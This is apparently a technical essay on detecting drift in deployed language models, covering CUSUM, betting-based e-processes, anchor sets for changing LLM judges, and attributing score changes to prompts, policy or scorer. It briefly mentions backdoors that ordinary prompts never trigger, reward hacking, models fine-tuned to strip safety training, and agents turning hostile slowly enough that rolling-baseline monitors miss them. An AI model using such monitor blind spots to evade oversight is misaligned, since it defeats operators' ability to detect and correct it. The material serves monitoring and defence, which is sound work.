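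The Query-KL figure isn't strictly a KL divergence, because the prompts came from a fixed dataset and not from the policy. The team used a formula like $k_3$, which is positive whether prompts become more or less probable. A value of 0.968 could mean that log-probabilities rose by 1.80 or fell by 1.13, so it doesn't show whether perplexity would rise or fall. The rewards also came from an automatic checker, so the size of the effect could be quite different in RLHF.

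Even a small effect would distort the results of a monitor that scores prompts with the current policy. If training lowers the log-probability of prompt tokens by an average of 0.1 nats, the perplexity of an unchanged set of prompts rises from 20 to 22.1, which looks like a change in what users are asking for. A fixed external model would give the same perplexity as before. The operator should store that model's weights and tokenizer and keep using it when the policy changes. Scoring stored prompts with each new policy is still useful for measuring changes in the policy itself.

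An alarm on the fixed model's perplexity should trigger when the average falls as well as when it rises. If users of a tax assistant start asking for bedtime stories, the average will probably fall. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test against the baseline also detects changes that leave the average unchanged.

A measure that only weakly separates individual new prompts from old ones can still detect a shift across thousands of prompts. If log-perplexities are normally distributed with the same spread for old and new prompts, an AUROC of 0.776 means that their averages differ by 1.07 standard deviations. If a tenth of the traffic switches to the new kind, the overall average moves by 0.107 standard deviations, which is more than three standard errors with 2,000 prompts in each sample. For text like the annual reports, with an AUROC of 0.483, the same switch would move the average by only 0.006 standard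 deviations, and detecting it as clearly would take more than 600,000 prompts in each sample. A two-sample test on the prompts' wording or embeddings is a much better way to look for such a change.

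## How can a monitor check continuously without constant false alarms?

Thirty independent daily tests at the 5% level have a 79% chance ($1-0.95^{30}$) of raising at least one false alarm. Running each test at the 0.17% level keeps the total chance below 5% for those thirty days, but a deployed system has no set end date. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that repeating a test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm, even on a stable model. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found that a common form of repeated testing, which retests the most recent scores whenever a new one arrives, raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

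Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, gives a general form for continuous monitoring. Each interaction receives a score $Z_t$, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for any other answer. A statistic $W_t$ combines all the scores so far, and the alarm goes off the first time it exceeds a threshold $b$:

$$\tau = \inf\{t\ge 1 : W_t(Z_1,\dots,Z_t) > b\}.$$

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection.

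### Control charts and CUSUM

The simplest monitor is a Shewhart control chart, which factories have used for about a century. The operator computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a daily measurement over a healthy period, then raises an alarm on any day outside $\mu\pm 3\sigma$. If the daily values are independent and normally distributed, false alarms come about 370 days apart on average. But each alarm decision uses only the current day's value, so the chart is slow to detect small, lasting changes. If the mean shifts by one standard deviation, an alarm takes 44 days on average.

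CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up the evidence from successive days. With $z_t$ as the number of standard deviations by which day $t$ exceeds the baseline mean,

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5).$$

CUSUM measures how many standard deviations each day's value is above the baseline, subtracts 0.5, and adds the result to a running sum, which resets to zero if it turns negative. Starting from zero, three days at 1.2, 0.8 and 1.5 standard deviations above the baseline give sums of 0.7, 1.0 and 2.0. A second sum tracks decreases in the same way. If the alarm goes off when either sum reaches 5, false alarms come about 465 days apart, yet CUSUM detects a one-standard-deviation shift in about 10 days.

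*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) explains that when the distributions before and after a change are both known, no method with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. In practice, these distributions are rarely known. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini to detect drift within long conversations, then applied it unchanged to two other models. The rule detected the drift in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. In ordinary conversations, performance also declined from the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a baseline.

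CUSUM's performance also depends on the score it adds up. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used CUSUM to find where an answer starts to contain invented content. With a learned score, CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the change in the cases it caught, compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate.

### Betting against "no change"

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that an operator can check at any moment without raising the false-alarm rate. It works like a series of bets. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the system has changed. Each bet has to be fair or unfavourable if nothing has changed, so a bettor who becomes rich is evidence of a change. With $W_t$ as the bettor's wealth after $t$ answers and $S_t$ as the multiplier from the latest bet,

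$$W_0=1,\qquad W_t=W_{t-1}\times S_t,\qquad \mathbb E[S_t\mid\text{past}]\le 1\ \text{ if nothing has changed.}$$

Suppose 10% of a healthy policy's answers show a flagged behaviour, such as an unnecessary refusal. Each flagged answer multiplies the wealth by 1.9, and each unflagged answer multiplies it by 0.9. The expected multiplier is $0.1\times1.9+0.9\times0.9=1$, so the bet is fair. If only the third and fifth of the first five answers are flagged, the wealth goes from 1 to 0.90, 0.81, 1.54, 1.39 and 2.63.

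Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm:

$$P\big(\sup_t W_t \ge 1/\alpha\big)\le\alpha .$$

For $\alpha=5\%$, the alarm threshold is 20. If an unchanged policy had a 10% chance of ever taking the wealth to 20, a bettor who started with 1 unit and stopped at 20 would end with at least $0.1\times20=2$ units on average, which is impossible in a fair game. By the same reasoning, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the monitor, however often the operator looks.

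If the rate of flagged answers doubles to 20%, the log of the wealth grows on average by $0.2\ln1.9+0.8\ln0.9\approx0.044$ per answer. The wealth then takes roughly $\ln20/0.044\approx68$ answers to reach 20, though the number varies a lot from run to run.

The bettor may change the size of each bet, but only before seeing the next answer. A large bet loses money when the change in the rate is small. With multipliers of 1.9 and 0.9, the wealth grows only if the rate exceeds about 14%. Smaller multipliers of 1.18 and 0.98 are also fair at 10%, and they can detect a rise to 12%.

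| Bet | Answers needed at a 20% rate | Answers needed at a 12% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 0.9 | 68 | Wealth tends to shrink |
| 1.18 and 0.98 | 177 | 1,440 |
| Half the starting money on each | At most 84 | At most 1,770 |

Splitting the money is a good choice for an operator who doesn't know how large the change will be. It detects a large change only 16 answers later and still detects the small one.

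### Starting a new bet at every answer

A bettor who starts long before the change loses nearly all their wealth before it happens. In the example, wealth falls to about $5\times10^{-14}$ after 1,000 healthy answers. If the rate then doubled, the monitor would need about 760 answers, instead of 68, to raise an alarm.

Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new bet with 1 new unit of money at every answer. The total wealth $M_t$ then follows the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion, named after two statisticians:

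$$M_t = S_t\,(M_{t-1}+1),\qquad M_0=0 .$$

A total of this kind is called an e-detector. If nothing has changed, the expected total is at most the money put in, 1 unit per answer. An alarm threshold of $A$ therefore gives at least $A$ answers on average before a false alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also proves, for a detector of this type, that the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ answers is at most $m/A$.

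This guarantee is weaker than the one from Ville's inequality, since a false alarm will probably happen eventually. Starting each new bet with less money than the last can limit the chance of ever having one, but Shin and colleagues note that the detection delay then grows with the age of the monitor. A known average time between false alarms seems more useful for a system that may run for years.

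The threshold must be much higher than 20, since a monitor that averages one false alarm every 20 answers would be useless. An operator who checks 1,000 answers a day and accepts one false alarm a year needs a threshold of 365,000. Detecting a doubled rate then takes about $\ln(365{,}000)/0.044\approx290$ answers, or seven hours of checking. The chance of a false alarm in the first week is at most 1.9%.

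Detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the threshold, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds 52 answers to the delay in detecting a rise from 10% to 20%. The size of the change matters far more. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the best possible delay is proportional to the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, divided by the KL divergence between the two distributions. A rise from 10% to 20% has a divergence of 0.044 nats per answer. A rise from 10% to 12% is a fifth as large but takes 21 times as many answers to detect, because its divergence is only 0.0021 nats per answer.

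### How much change to tolerate

An operator can also set the bet to tolerate changes that are too small to matter. To tolerate rates up to 12%, the operator could use multipliers of 1.88 and 0.88, which are fair at 12% and lose money at lower rates. At a 20% rate, wealth then takes about 125 answers to reach 20, instead of 68.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a tolerance into an e-process that compares two versions of a model. It works as follows:

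1. Send the same prompt to the baseline model and the current model.
2. Score both answers for some behaviour, such as toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Call the scores $b$ and $b'$.
3. Pass both scores through a small neural network $\phi$, trained on earlier answers to tell the models apart.
4. Multiply the wealth by $\big(1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')\big)/e^{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, and raise an alarm if it reaches $1/\alpha$.
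5. Retrain the network with the new scores included, and continue with the next prompt.

The distance between the two models is the largest average difference $\phi(b)-\phi(b')$ that any network of the chosen type could produce. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the numerator averages at most $1+\epsilon$, which is never more than $e^\epsilon$, so the bet isn't favourable.

Richter and colleagues first set the tolerance to zero and fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training. The test detected even the least altered versions of Llama-3 8B in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 answers per model. False alarms stayed below 5% with unchanged models. When they ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test after every batch of 25, it raised false alarms in 4 of 72 runs, compared with 1 for the e-process. This difference is too small to prove much, so the mathematical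 guarantee is the better reason to prefer the e-process.

They then chose tolerances by measuring changes that an operator would probably accept. Changing Llama-3 8B's sampling settings moved its toxicity scores by a distance of 0.0038. With this as the tolerance, the test still detected all five versions they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. One of them, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version trained to refuse less.

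A tolerance chosen this way can be too generous. For translation, the team set the tolerance to the distance between answers with and without worked examples in the prompt. With Llama-3 8B, the tolerance was 0.0072, and the test nearly always detected a switch to a better translation model within 100 answers. With Llama-3 70B, it was 0.0604, because the examples helped that model much more. With this larger tolerance, the test accepted a switch to another model in all ten runs, although the average translation score rose from 0.079 to 0.123. An operator should therefore check how large a change a tolerance allows, in ordinary units, before using it.

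The test also needs a reliable scorer for the behaviour being monitored. Richter and colleagues warn that it isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that ordinary prompts never trigger.

### Monitoring errors with few human labels

Counting refusals takes little effort, but checking whether answers are correct may require people. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many labels from another model. Suppose the labelling model marks 20% of 1,500 answers as wrong. On a separate random sample of 100 answers, it marks 21% as wrong, while people mark 26%. The model's rate is 5 percentage points too low on that sample, so adding 5 points to the original 20% gives a corrected estimate of 25%. A poor labelling model makes this estimate noisier but doesn't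 bias it.

The monitor tracks the average error rate since deployment and calculates a lower confidence bound on it that is valid at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate by more than a tolerance.

In one experiment, a 2-billion-parameter model answered questions that became harder after step 200. Each step supplied one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. The average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 when it used human labels alone. The choice of labelling model made a larger difference. Among five compared, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest and step 450 with GPT-4.1.

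These delays are long, even though the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. The main weakness for long-term monitoring is that the average counts old results as much as new ones. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 1,000 steps, the average takes another 333 steps to rise by 5 percentage points. If the jump comes after 10,000 steps, the same rise takes 3,333 steps. Restarting the average at every approved release would limit this problem, but not for a model that stays in service for a long time.

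### Learning what to look for

All these monitors require the operator to choose a score in advance. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the bettor work out what has changed. Before each new item, the program estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier $\hat f_t$ to distinguish earlier items from later ones. It bets that the new item $X_t$ will look like the later ones. The return compares the classifier's output on that item with its average on $m$ stored baseline items $Z_i$:

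$$r_t=\hat f_t(X_t)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\hat f_t(Z_i),\qquad M_t=(1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda r_t).$$

The experiments used a bet size $\lambda$ of 0.5. The classifier must never train on the stored items, because its average on them would then be misleading.

One version of the method uses embeddings, and another uses yes-or-no questions about the items, proposed by a language model. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The version with questions learned to use ones about ambience and detected the change fastest, even faster than a fixed monitor that compared the reviews' embeddings with a text about ambience.

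The team also monitored an AI system that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, using notes from 60 days before and after a known model update. Embeddings worked better than questions, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes. But the questions were more useful for understanding the change. They showed that clinicians needed to reorganize the drafts and remove irrelevant material less, which matched the rheumatologists' reports. Averaging the wealth of the embedding and question versions gave fast detection in every experiment.

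The false-alarm guarantee becomes exact only as the number of stored items approaches infinity. Zhou and colleagues found that 30 were enough in their tests, but their streams had at most a few hundred items. If a classifier's output has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average estimated from 30 stored items is typically off by 0.055. If that error were in the wrong direction and the classifier stayed the same, the wealth from a single bet would reach 1,000 after about 440 items, even without drift. With 300 stored items, the typical error would be 0.017, too small to make the wealth grow. A monitor meant to run for months should therefore store far more than 30 items.

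### When answers depend on each other

Successive answers are often related because users react to earlier answers and continue the same conversation. Xie therefore recommends treating a deployed model's interactions as a dependent sequence. An e-process doesn't require independent answers, but each bet must be fair given everything that came before.

Suppose each conversation contains ten answers, and the flagged behaviour appears in all of them or none. The overall rate is still 10%, but one conversation with the behaviour multiplies the wealth by $1.9^{10}\approx613$ and sets off an alarm at a threshold of 20. The monitor can avoid this by betting once per conversation, with a multiplier of $0.9+f$, where $f$ is the share of the conversation's answers that are flagged. The bet is then fair again if successive conversations are unrelated.

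Regular cycles cause a similar problem. If the healthy rate is 8% on weekdays and 15% at weekends, the average is 10%, but a bet that is fair at 10% makes money every weekend. The operator can use a separate baseline for each period. It can also send the policy a fixed set of test prompts in random order, which removes both kinds of dependence but can't detect changes in what users ask.

### Slow drift and rolling baselines

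A monitor with a rolling baseline can miss even a large change if it happens slowly. Suppose the flagged rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, and the monitor compares each day with the previous 30. The difference stays at about 1.6 points however long the drift continues. With 500 answers a day and a starting rate of 10%, the three-standard-deviation limit is about 4 points, so the monitor would rarely raise an alarm, even though the rate would rise from 10% to 28% in 180 days.

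In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested fixed and rolling baselines in simulated groups of AI agents. Fixed baselines raised alarms when agents legitimately learned new facts, while rolling baselines missed an agent if it turned hostile slowly enough. They conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. An operator who uses a fixed baseline for a released policy can run a rolling one alongside it to detect sudden changes.

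### Watching many signals at once

For e-processes, the Bonferroni correction multiplies the alarm threshold by the number of signals. With a total false-alarm limit of 5%, the threshold is 20 for a single signal and 2,000 for each of 100 signals. Detection delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold, so detecting a doubled rate takes about 172 answers with 100 signals, instead of 68 with one.

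The larger problem is that each signal may receive little data. If a topic makes up 1% of traffic, the monitor will see about 17,200 answers in total before it has 172 on that topic. Combining topics isn't a good solution because a change in one can disappear in the overall average. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline limited to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic did. Kaplan similarly found that a single overall score would have missed drift concentrated in a few tendencies. Sampling more answers from rare but important topics reduces the delay.

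Averaging the wealth across signals is another valid way to combine them, and it works better when several signals change together. If 10 of the 100 rates double, the average reaches 20 once each of those ten has a wealth of about 200, which takes roughly 120 answers.

After an alarm, Xie's suggested responses include recalibration, human review and suspending a feature.

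## Which part changed: the prompts, the model or the scorer?

Recalibrating a reward model after an alarm helps only if the reward model changed. If the policy has become worse, recalibration could hide the decline. An operator can't tell from the average score whether the prompts, the policy or the reward model changed, but can find out by varying one at a time while holding the other two fixed.

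### A rising mean with falling scores

Suppose half of an assistant's traffic is coding and half is casual chat. Coding then grows to 80%, while the scores in both categories fall by 0.1.

| | Share before | Score before | Share now | Score now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 2.0 | 80% | 1.9 |
| Chat | 50% | 0.5 | 20% | 0.4 |
| All prompts | | 1.25 | | 1.60 |

The mean rises by 0.35 although both categories got worse, so an alarm for falling scores wouldn't go off. Weighting the new scores by the old shares removes the effect of the new mix and gives a mean of $0.5\times1.9+0.5\times0.4=1.15$, which is 0.1 below the baseline.

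In general, let $p_c$ be the share of category $c$ and $m_c$ its mean score, with 0 for the baseline period and 1 for the current one. The change in the mean splits exactly into two parts:

$$\bar m_1-\bar m_0=\underbrace{\sum_c (p_{c,1}-p_{c,0})\,m_{c,0}}_{\text{change of mix}}+\underbrace{\sum_c p_{c,1}\,(m_{c,1}-m_{c,0})}_{\text{change within categories}} .$$

Here the change in mix adds 0.45 and the change within categories subtracts 0.10. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the same split for prediction errors. The split resembles the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition of 1973, which *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) describes as regularly used to explain disparities.

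The size of each part can depend on the choice of weights. If coding scores had fallen by 0.3 and chat scores had risen by 0.1, the change within categories would be −0.10 with the old shares and −0.22 with the new ones. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every order in which the changes could have happened. With two factors, that gives −0.16. For monitoring a policy, I'd keep the old shares because that makes results comparable from month to month.

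Reweighting also works only for categories that appear in both periods. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares performance only on a shared distribution, made up of inputs found in both periods. If users start uploading contracts for the first time, the operator has no old score for that category and should report it separately.

Broad categories cause an error that is harder to notice. Suppose half of the coding prompts are easy and score 2.5, and half are hard and score 1.5. If the hard share grows to 60%, the coding average falls from 2.0 to 1.9, the same drop as in the table, even though neither the policy nor the scorer has changed. Finer categories reduce this error until they contain too few prompts for a reliable average, while a fixed set of stored prompts avoids it.

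### Fixed prompts and fixed answers

A category's score still depends on both the policy and the scorer. An operator who kept the baseline prompts and answers can separate all three parts as follows:

1. Score the stored answers again with the current scorer. The prompts and answers are the same as before, so any change comes from the scorer.
2. Send the stored prompts to the current policy, and use one scorer for both the old and the new answers. Any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the policy.
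3. Sort the old and new traffic into categories, compare the shares, and reweight. What remains should roughly match the combined effect from steps 1 and 2. If it doesn't, the categories are probably too broad, or the stored prompts no longer resemble the traffic.

Suppose the stored prompts are half coding and half chat, and the operator gets these averages:

| | Old scorer | Current scorer |
|---|---|---|
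| Old answers | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Current answers | 0.85 | 1.15 |

The score fell by only 0.1, from 1.25 to 1.15, because the policy got 0.4 worse while the scorer began giving every answer 0.3 more. An operator who saw only the 0.1 might have ignored it. With a reward model, the 0.3 may only reflect a different arbitrary zero point, but the 0.4 comes from comparing answers to the same prompts under the same scorer, so the zero point cancels.

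The right-hand column is enough to measure the change in the policy. If the old scorer was a hosted model that its provider has withdrawn, the operator can still score the stored answers with the new one. If both scorers are available and disagree about how much the policy changed, people need to judge some of the new answers.

The number of stored prompts limits how small a change the test can detect. If the score difference between the old and new answer to a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.8, then 1,000 prompts give a margin of error of about 0.05. A drop of 0.1 would be clear, but a drop of 0.03 could be noise.

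"Policy" in step 2 covers everything between the prompt and the answer, including the system prompt, the sampling settings and the serving software. Running the release copy of the weights in today's software shows whether a change in the weights caused the drift.

### An anchor set for a judge that changes unannounced

Many operators use another company's language model as a judge, and may not know when it has changed. Li built a monitor for this situation. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a stronger judge scores a random 30% of them. The monitor uses e-processes, the betting tests that an operator can check at any time, to detect falling quality in each topic and on each scoring criterion. These tests use the strong judge's scores as the ground truth, so if that judge becomes harsher, the product can appear to have become worse.

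To tell the two apart, Li added an anchor set of 200 stored answers with human ratings. At every fifth answer in the stream, the current strong judge also scores one anchor, chosen at random. With $y$ as the judge's score and $h$ as the human rating, both between 0 and 1, the rescaled gap is

$$g=\frac{y-h+1}{2}.$$

The baseline $g_0$ is the original judge's average gap over the whole anchor set. A second family of e-processes tests whether the gap has moved. In the bet that the judge has become harsher, each anchor multiplies the wealth by $1+\lambda(g_0-g)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. A matching bet is for the judge having become more lenient. With five scoring criteria, two directions and a 10% limit on false alarms, the alarm threshold is 100.

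Suppose the original judge agreed with people on average, so that $g_0=0.5$, and the new judge scores every anchor 0.25 too low. Then $g=0.375$, and with $\lambda=1$ each anchor multiplies the wealth by 1.125. The wealth reaches 100 after 40 anchors, or about 200 answers in the stream. A change in the policy can't affect this process, because the anchors are stored answers.

A harsher judge also lowers the scores of new answers, so the quality alarm may go off before the anchor alarm. The verdict therefore waits for a guard window of $W$ answers. With $\tau_{\text{sys}}$ and $\tau_{\text{anc}}$ as the times of the quality alarm and the anchor alarm, and $\infty$ for an alarm that never goes off, the rule is

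$$\text{verdict}=\begin{cases}\text{none} & \text{if neither alarm goes off,}\\ \text{judge} & \text{if } \tau_{\text{anc}}<\infty \text{ and } \tau_{\text{anc}}\le\tau_{\text{sys}}+W,\\ \text{system} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the quality alarm goes off at answer 700 and $W$ is 300, an anchor alarm at answer 900 gives the verdict "judge". If no anchor alarm has gone off by answer 1,000, the verdict is "system".

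### How well the verdicts worked

Li used stored scores to simulate streams of 1,200 answers, with a change after the first 300. The scores came from two datasets, one of assistant answers and one of summaries, and Li ran each condition 60 times.

In the silent upgrade, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge, which changed the average score on each criterion by at most 0.07. On assistant answers, the monitor returned "judge" in 60 of 60 runs, with a median delay of 498 answers. The detection rate is 97% in a separate comparison, probably because it excludes two alarms that came before the change. On summaries, the monitor caught the upgrade in 50 of 60 runs. With only 50 anchors and one check every 20 answers, it caught the upgrade in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

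The judge upgrade was not misattributed to the system in any run, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new judge was mostly more lenient and the quality alarm goes off only when scores fall. Li acknowledges this and used a stricter judging prompt as the harder test. Under this prompt, the same judge had to reserve the top score for flawless work and pick the lower score when in doubt. Half of the 120 runs also contained a real decline in quality.

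| Guard window | "Judge" verdicts, assistant answers | "Judge" verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 answers | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 answers | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 answers | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The verdict in all the other runs was that the system had changed. The stricter prompt lowered scores more on summaries, so the anchor alarm went off sooner there. A longer window improved the verdicts without causing more false alarms, but an operator has to wait longer before attributing a real decline to the policy.

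The table counts a "judge" verdict as correct even if the product had also become worse, which was the case in 53 of the 110 correct verdicts on assistant answers. The rule returns "judge" whenever both alarms go off within the window, because a changed judge makes the quality alarm untrustworthy. An operator who took "judge" to mean that the product was fine would have missed the decline in all 53 runs. The verdict is a reason to rescore the stored answers, as in step 2, before drawing any conclusion about the policy.

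The anchor checks must also keep up with the quality checks. One test artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25. With 50 anchors checked every 20 answers, the monitor wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed. With 200 anchors checked every five answers, it never made this error on assistant answers.

On unchanged streams of assistant answers, the anchor process raised false alarms in 3% of runs, while the usual repeated testing with a rolling z-test raised them in 75%. A Page-Hinkley test, which is related to CUSUM, kept false alarms to 8% after calibration on unchanged streams, but it detected the silent upgrade in only 8% of runs. Li's whole monitor cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every answer.

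### Using anchors with a reward model

Li studied language models that act as judges. The main idea also applies to a reward model, because stored answers stay the same when the policy changes, but the statistics need adapting.

An operator who runs the reward model can score the whole anchor set at once. If the weights and software haven't changed, the scores should match the stored ones up to rounding, so a single comparison can detect a change without a betting-based test. The operator still needs human labels to find out whether the new scores are better or worse.

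The gap between a reward score and a human rating has no fixed meaning because the reward scale has an arbitrary zero. Li's bets also need scores with known limits, which most reward models don't produce. The operator can solve both problems by storing pairs of answers with the human's choice between them, then comparing each choice with the preference that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The predicted preference doesn't depend on the zero point and always lies between 0 and 1.

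Suppose an old reward model agrees with people on 146 of 200 anchor pairs and its replacement agrees on 150. The replacement corrects 14 of the old mistakes and makes 10 new ones. If the two models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 54% of the time, so the result is little evidence of improvement. But the models disagree on 24 pairs, and a policy trained against the new one could behave differently.

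### When the average hides the change

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that older and newer versions of three open models gave the same 348 research proposals. The newer Qwen model was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than the older one. The newer Gemma model was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. These opposite shifts largely cancelled out in the average, and subtracting a constant can't correct them.

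The newer Mistral model gave the same score to 93% of the 300 proposals outside the anchor set. It still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, so someone reading the rationales might not have noticed. The average score would show a moderate shift towards leniency, even though the scores had become nearly useless for ranking.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to the judge on anchors before a new version goes into use. It checks for three problems in order:

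1. More than half the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates good anchors from flawed ones. The operator shouldn't use the new judge.
2. The old and new judges' rankings agree less than two runs of the same judge do. The operator should rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
3. The ranking is stable, but more than 10% of items fall on different sides of the pass mark. The operator can recalibrate the scores.

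The comparison in item 2 matters because even an unchanged judge's ratings vary between runs. When a new version of Qwen replaced the old one, 37% of the top-rated proposals changed, but that was only 12 percentage points more than the change between repeated runs of one version. The team chose the thresholds after seeing much of its data, and two later tests on commercial models are the only independent check.

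Anchors can also give the wrong size for a shift. Gemma's newer version was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but only 0.11 on other proposals. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the figures were 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on other proposals. The anchors included proposals chosen for being clearly sound or clearly flawed, which may explain part of the mismatch. A random sample of ordinary answers would better estimate the average shift, while chosen examples are better for checking whether the judge can still tell good from bad.

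An operator also can't assume that a newer judge agrees better with people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five version changes in essay scoring. Agreement with human graders rose after one Claude Sonnet update and fell after the next. The study used hosted models, so these shifts could have come from new weights, new serving software or both.

### When no model has changed

A chat template is the code that turns a conversation into the text a model receives, with markers for each speaker's turn. If the template changes, the policy gets different input even though the user's words and the weights are the same. Verma describes what happens when the training and evaluation programs render the same conversation differently. The reward rises during training while the score on a separate evaluation falls, and badly formatted answers appear in the evaluation but never in training.

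Reward hacking also makes training reward rise while evaluation falls, so the formatting errors are the useful clue. Verma recommends storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of the rendered template with every run and sending evaluation prompts through the same code as training prompts. Hashing the rendered text is safer than hashing the template file because the program that fills in the template may change too. The test conversations should include several turns and a tool call, and should use a fixed date if the template inserts one.

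After release, the same kind of mismatch can break an assistant that uses tools. The policy writes tool calls in the format it learned, but the server is set up for another format and can't execute them. Verma suggests running one real request through the whole serving system before release.

Verma's runs used automatic checkers, and the book gives no figures for the effect of a template mismatch. But a learned reward model also takes conversations formatted with a template, so the fault can affect the scorer. Step 1 will reveal it only if the stored answers pass through the production code, because rescoring text rendered months ago would bypass the fault.

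Missing scores can also be mistaken for low ones. Verma warns that some training software counts a reward of "none" as zero. If the scorer fails on 5% of answers and the true mean is 1.25, the reported mean drops to 1.19. Logging failures separately from scores prevents this confusion.

Finding which part changed doesn't always reveal why it changed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes an error in TRL, an open-source training library, that corrupted the training gradients while the loss fell and the policy appeared to improve. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with the specification of DeepSeek-V3, an open model. Fixed prompts might have shown that the policy was getting worse, but retraining the policy with the same code would have repeated the error.

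### When stored items go out of date

Human labels reflect the standards of the people who wrote them. If a company decides that its assistant should give shorter medical answers, the old labels will still favour longer ones, and a judge that follows the new policy will appear to have drifted. Li recommends relabelling anchors periodically. During a changeover, the same judge should score both the old and the new anchor sets, so that the operator can tell whether a shift in scores comes from the new baseline or from a change in the judge.

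An unchanged judge can also become less accurate when the answers it scores change. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested this with customer-service conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5. They periodically revised the judge's prompt using recent human ratings, then abruptly changed the mix of conversations between two revisions. With one revision method, the judge's average error rose from 0.37 to 0.66 points, although the judge stayed the same. Its error had been 58% lower than the original prompt's before the mix changed, and was 12% higher just afterwards.

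Old anchors would not have revealed this, because the judge would have scored them the same as before. The remedy is to have people label a small random sample of current answers. Kleinkop and colleagues had an immediate human rating for every conversation. Deployed systems rarely do, so detection would be slower there.

Fixed prompts also go out of date. If contracts now make up 15% of traffic and none of the stored prompts involve a contract, the policy could handle contracts badly without affecting the fixed-prompt score. Adding a new set of prompts is better than replacing the old one, because replacement breaks the comparison with earlier months. The operator also has to keep stored prompts and anchors out of the training data, or scores on them may improve while performance on everything else stays the same.

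A change in the policy may also change the prompts. If the policy starts giving vague answers, users will ask more follow-up questions, and each follow-up prompt contains the policy's earlier answer. Reweighting would then attribute part of the policy's decline to the change in prompts. Comparing only the first prompt of each conversation removes the direct effect, but users who have learned to expect vague answers may word even their first question differently.

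## What revealed drift in deployed systems?

In the best-documented cases, people noticed drift before any automatic monitor detected it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several incidents from 2025 and 2026, with dates, causes and some figures. None of the accounts includes KL or perplexity measurements from the time of the incident, so judging which signal would have given an earlier warning takes some inference.

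### Two versions of GPT-4

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, an early study of the problem, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. In one task, they asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The June version skipped the reasoning and called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the same questions.

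The first version of the study tested only prime numbers, so "yes" was always the right answer. An essay published in response, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, reports a test with 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". That change would sharply lower the score on the original test even if the model were no less able. The essay also criticizes the coding test, which checked whether an answer would run exactly as written. The June version had started adding text around its code, so correct programs could fail.

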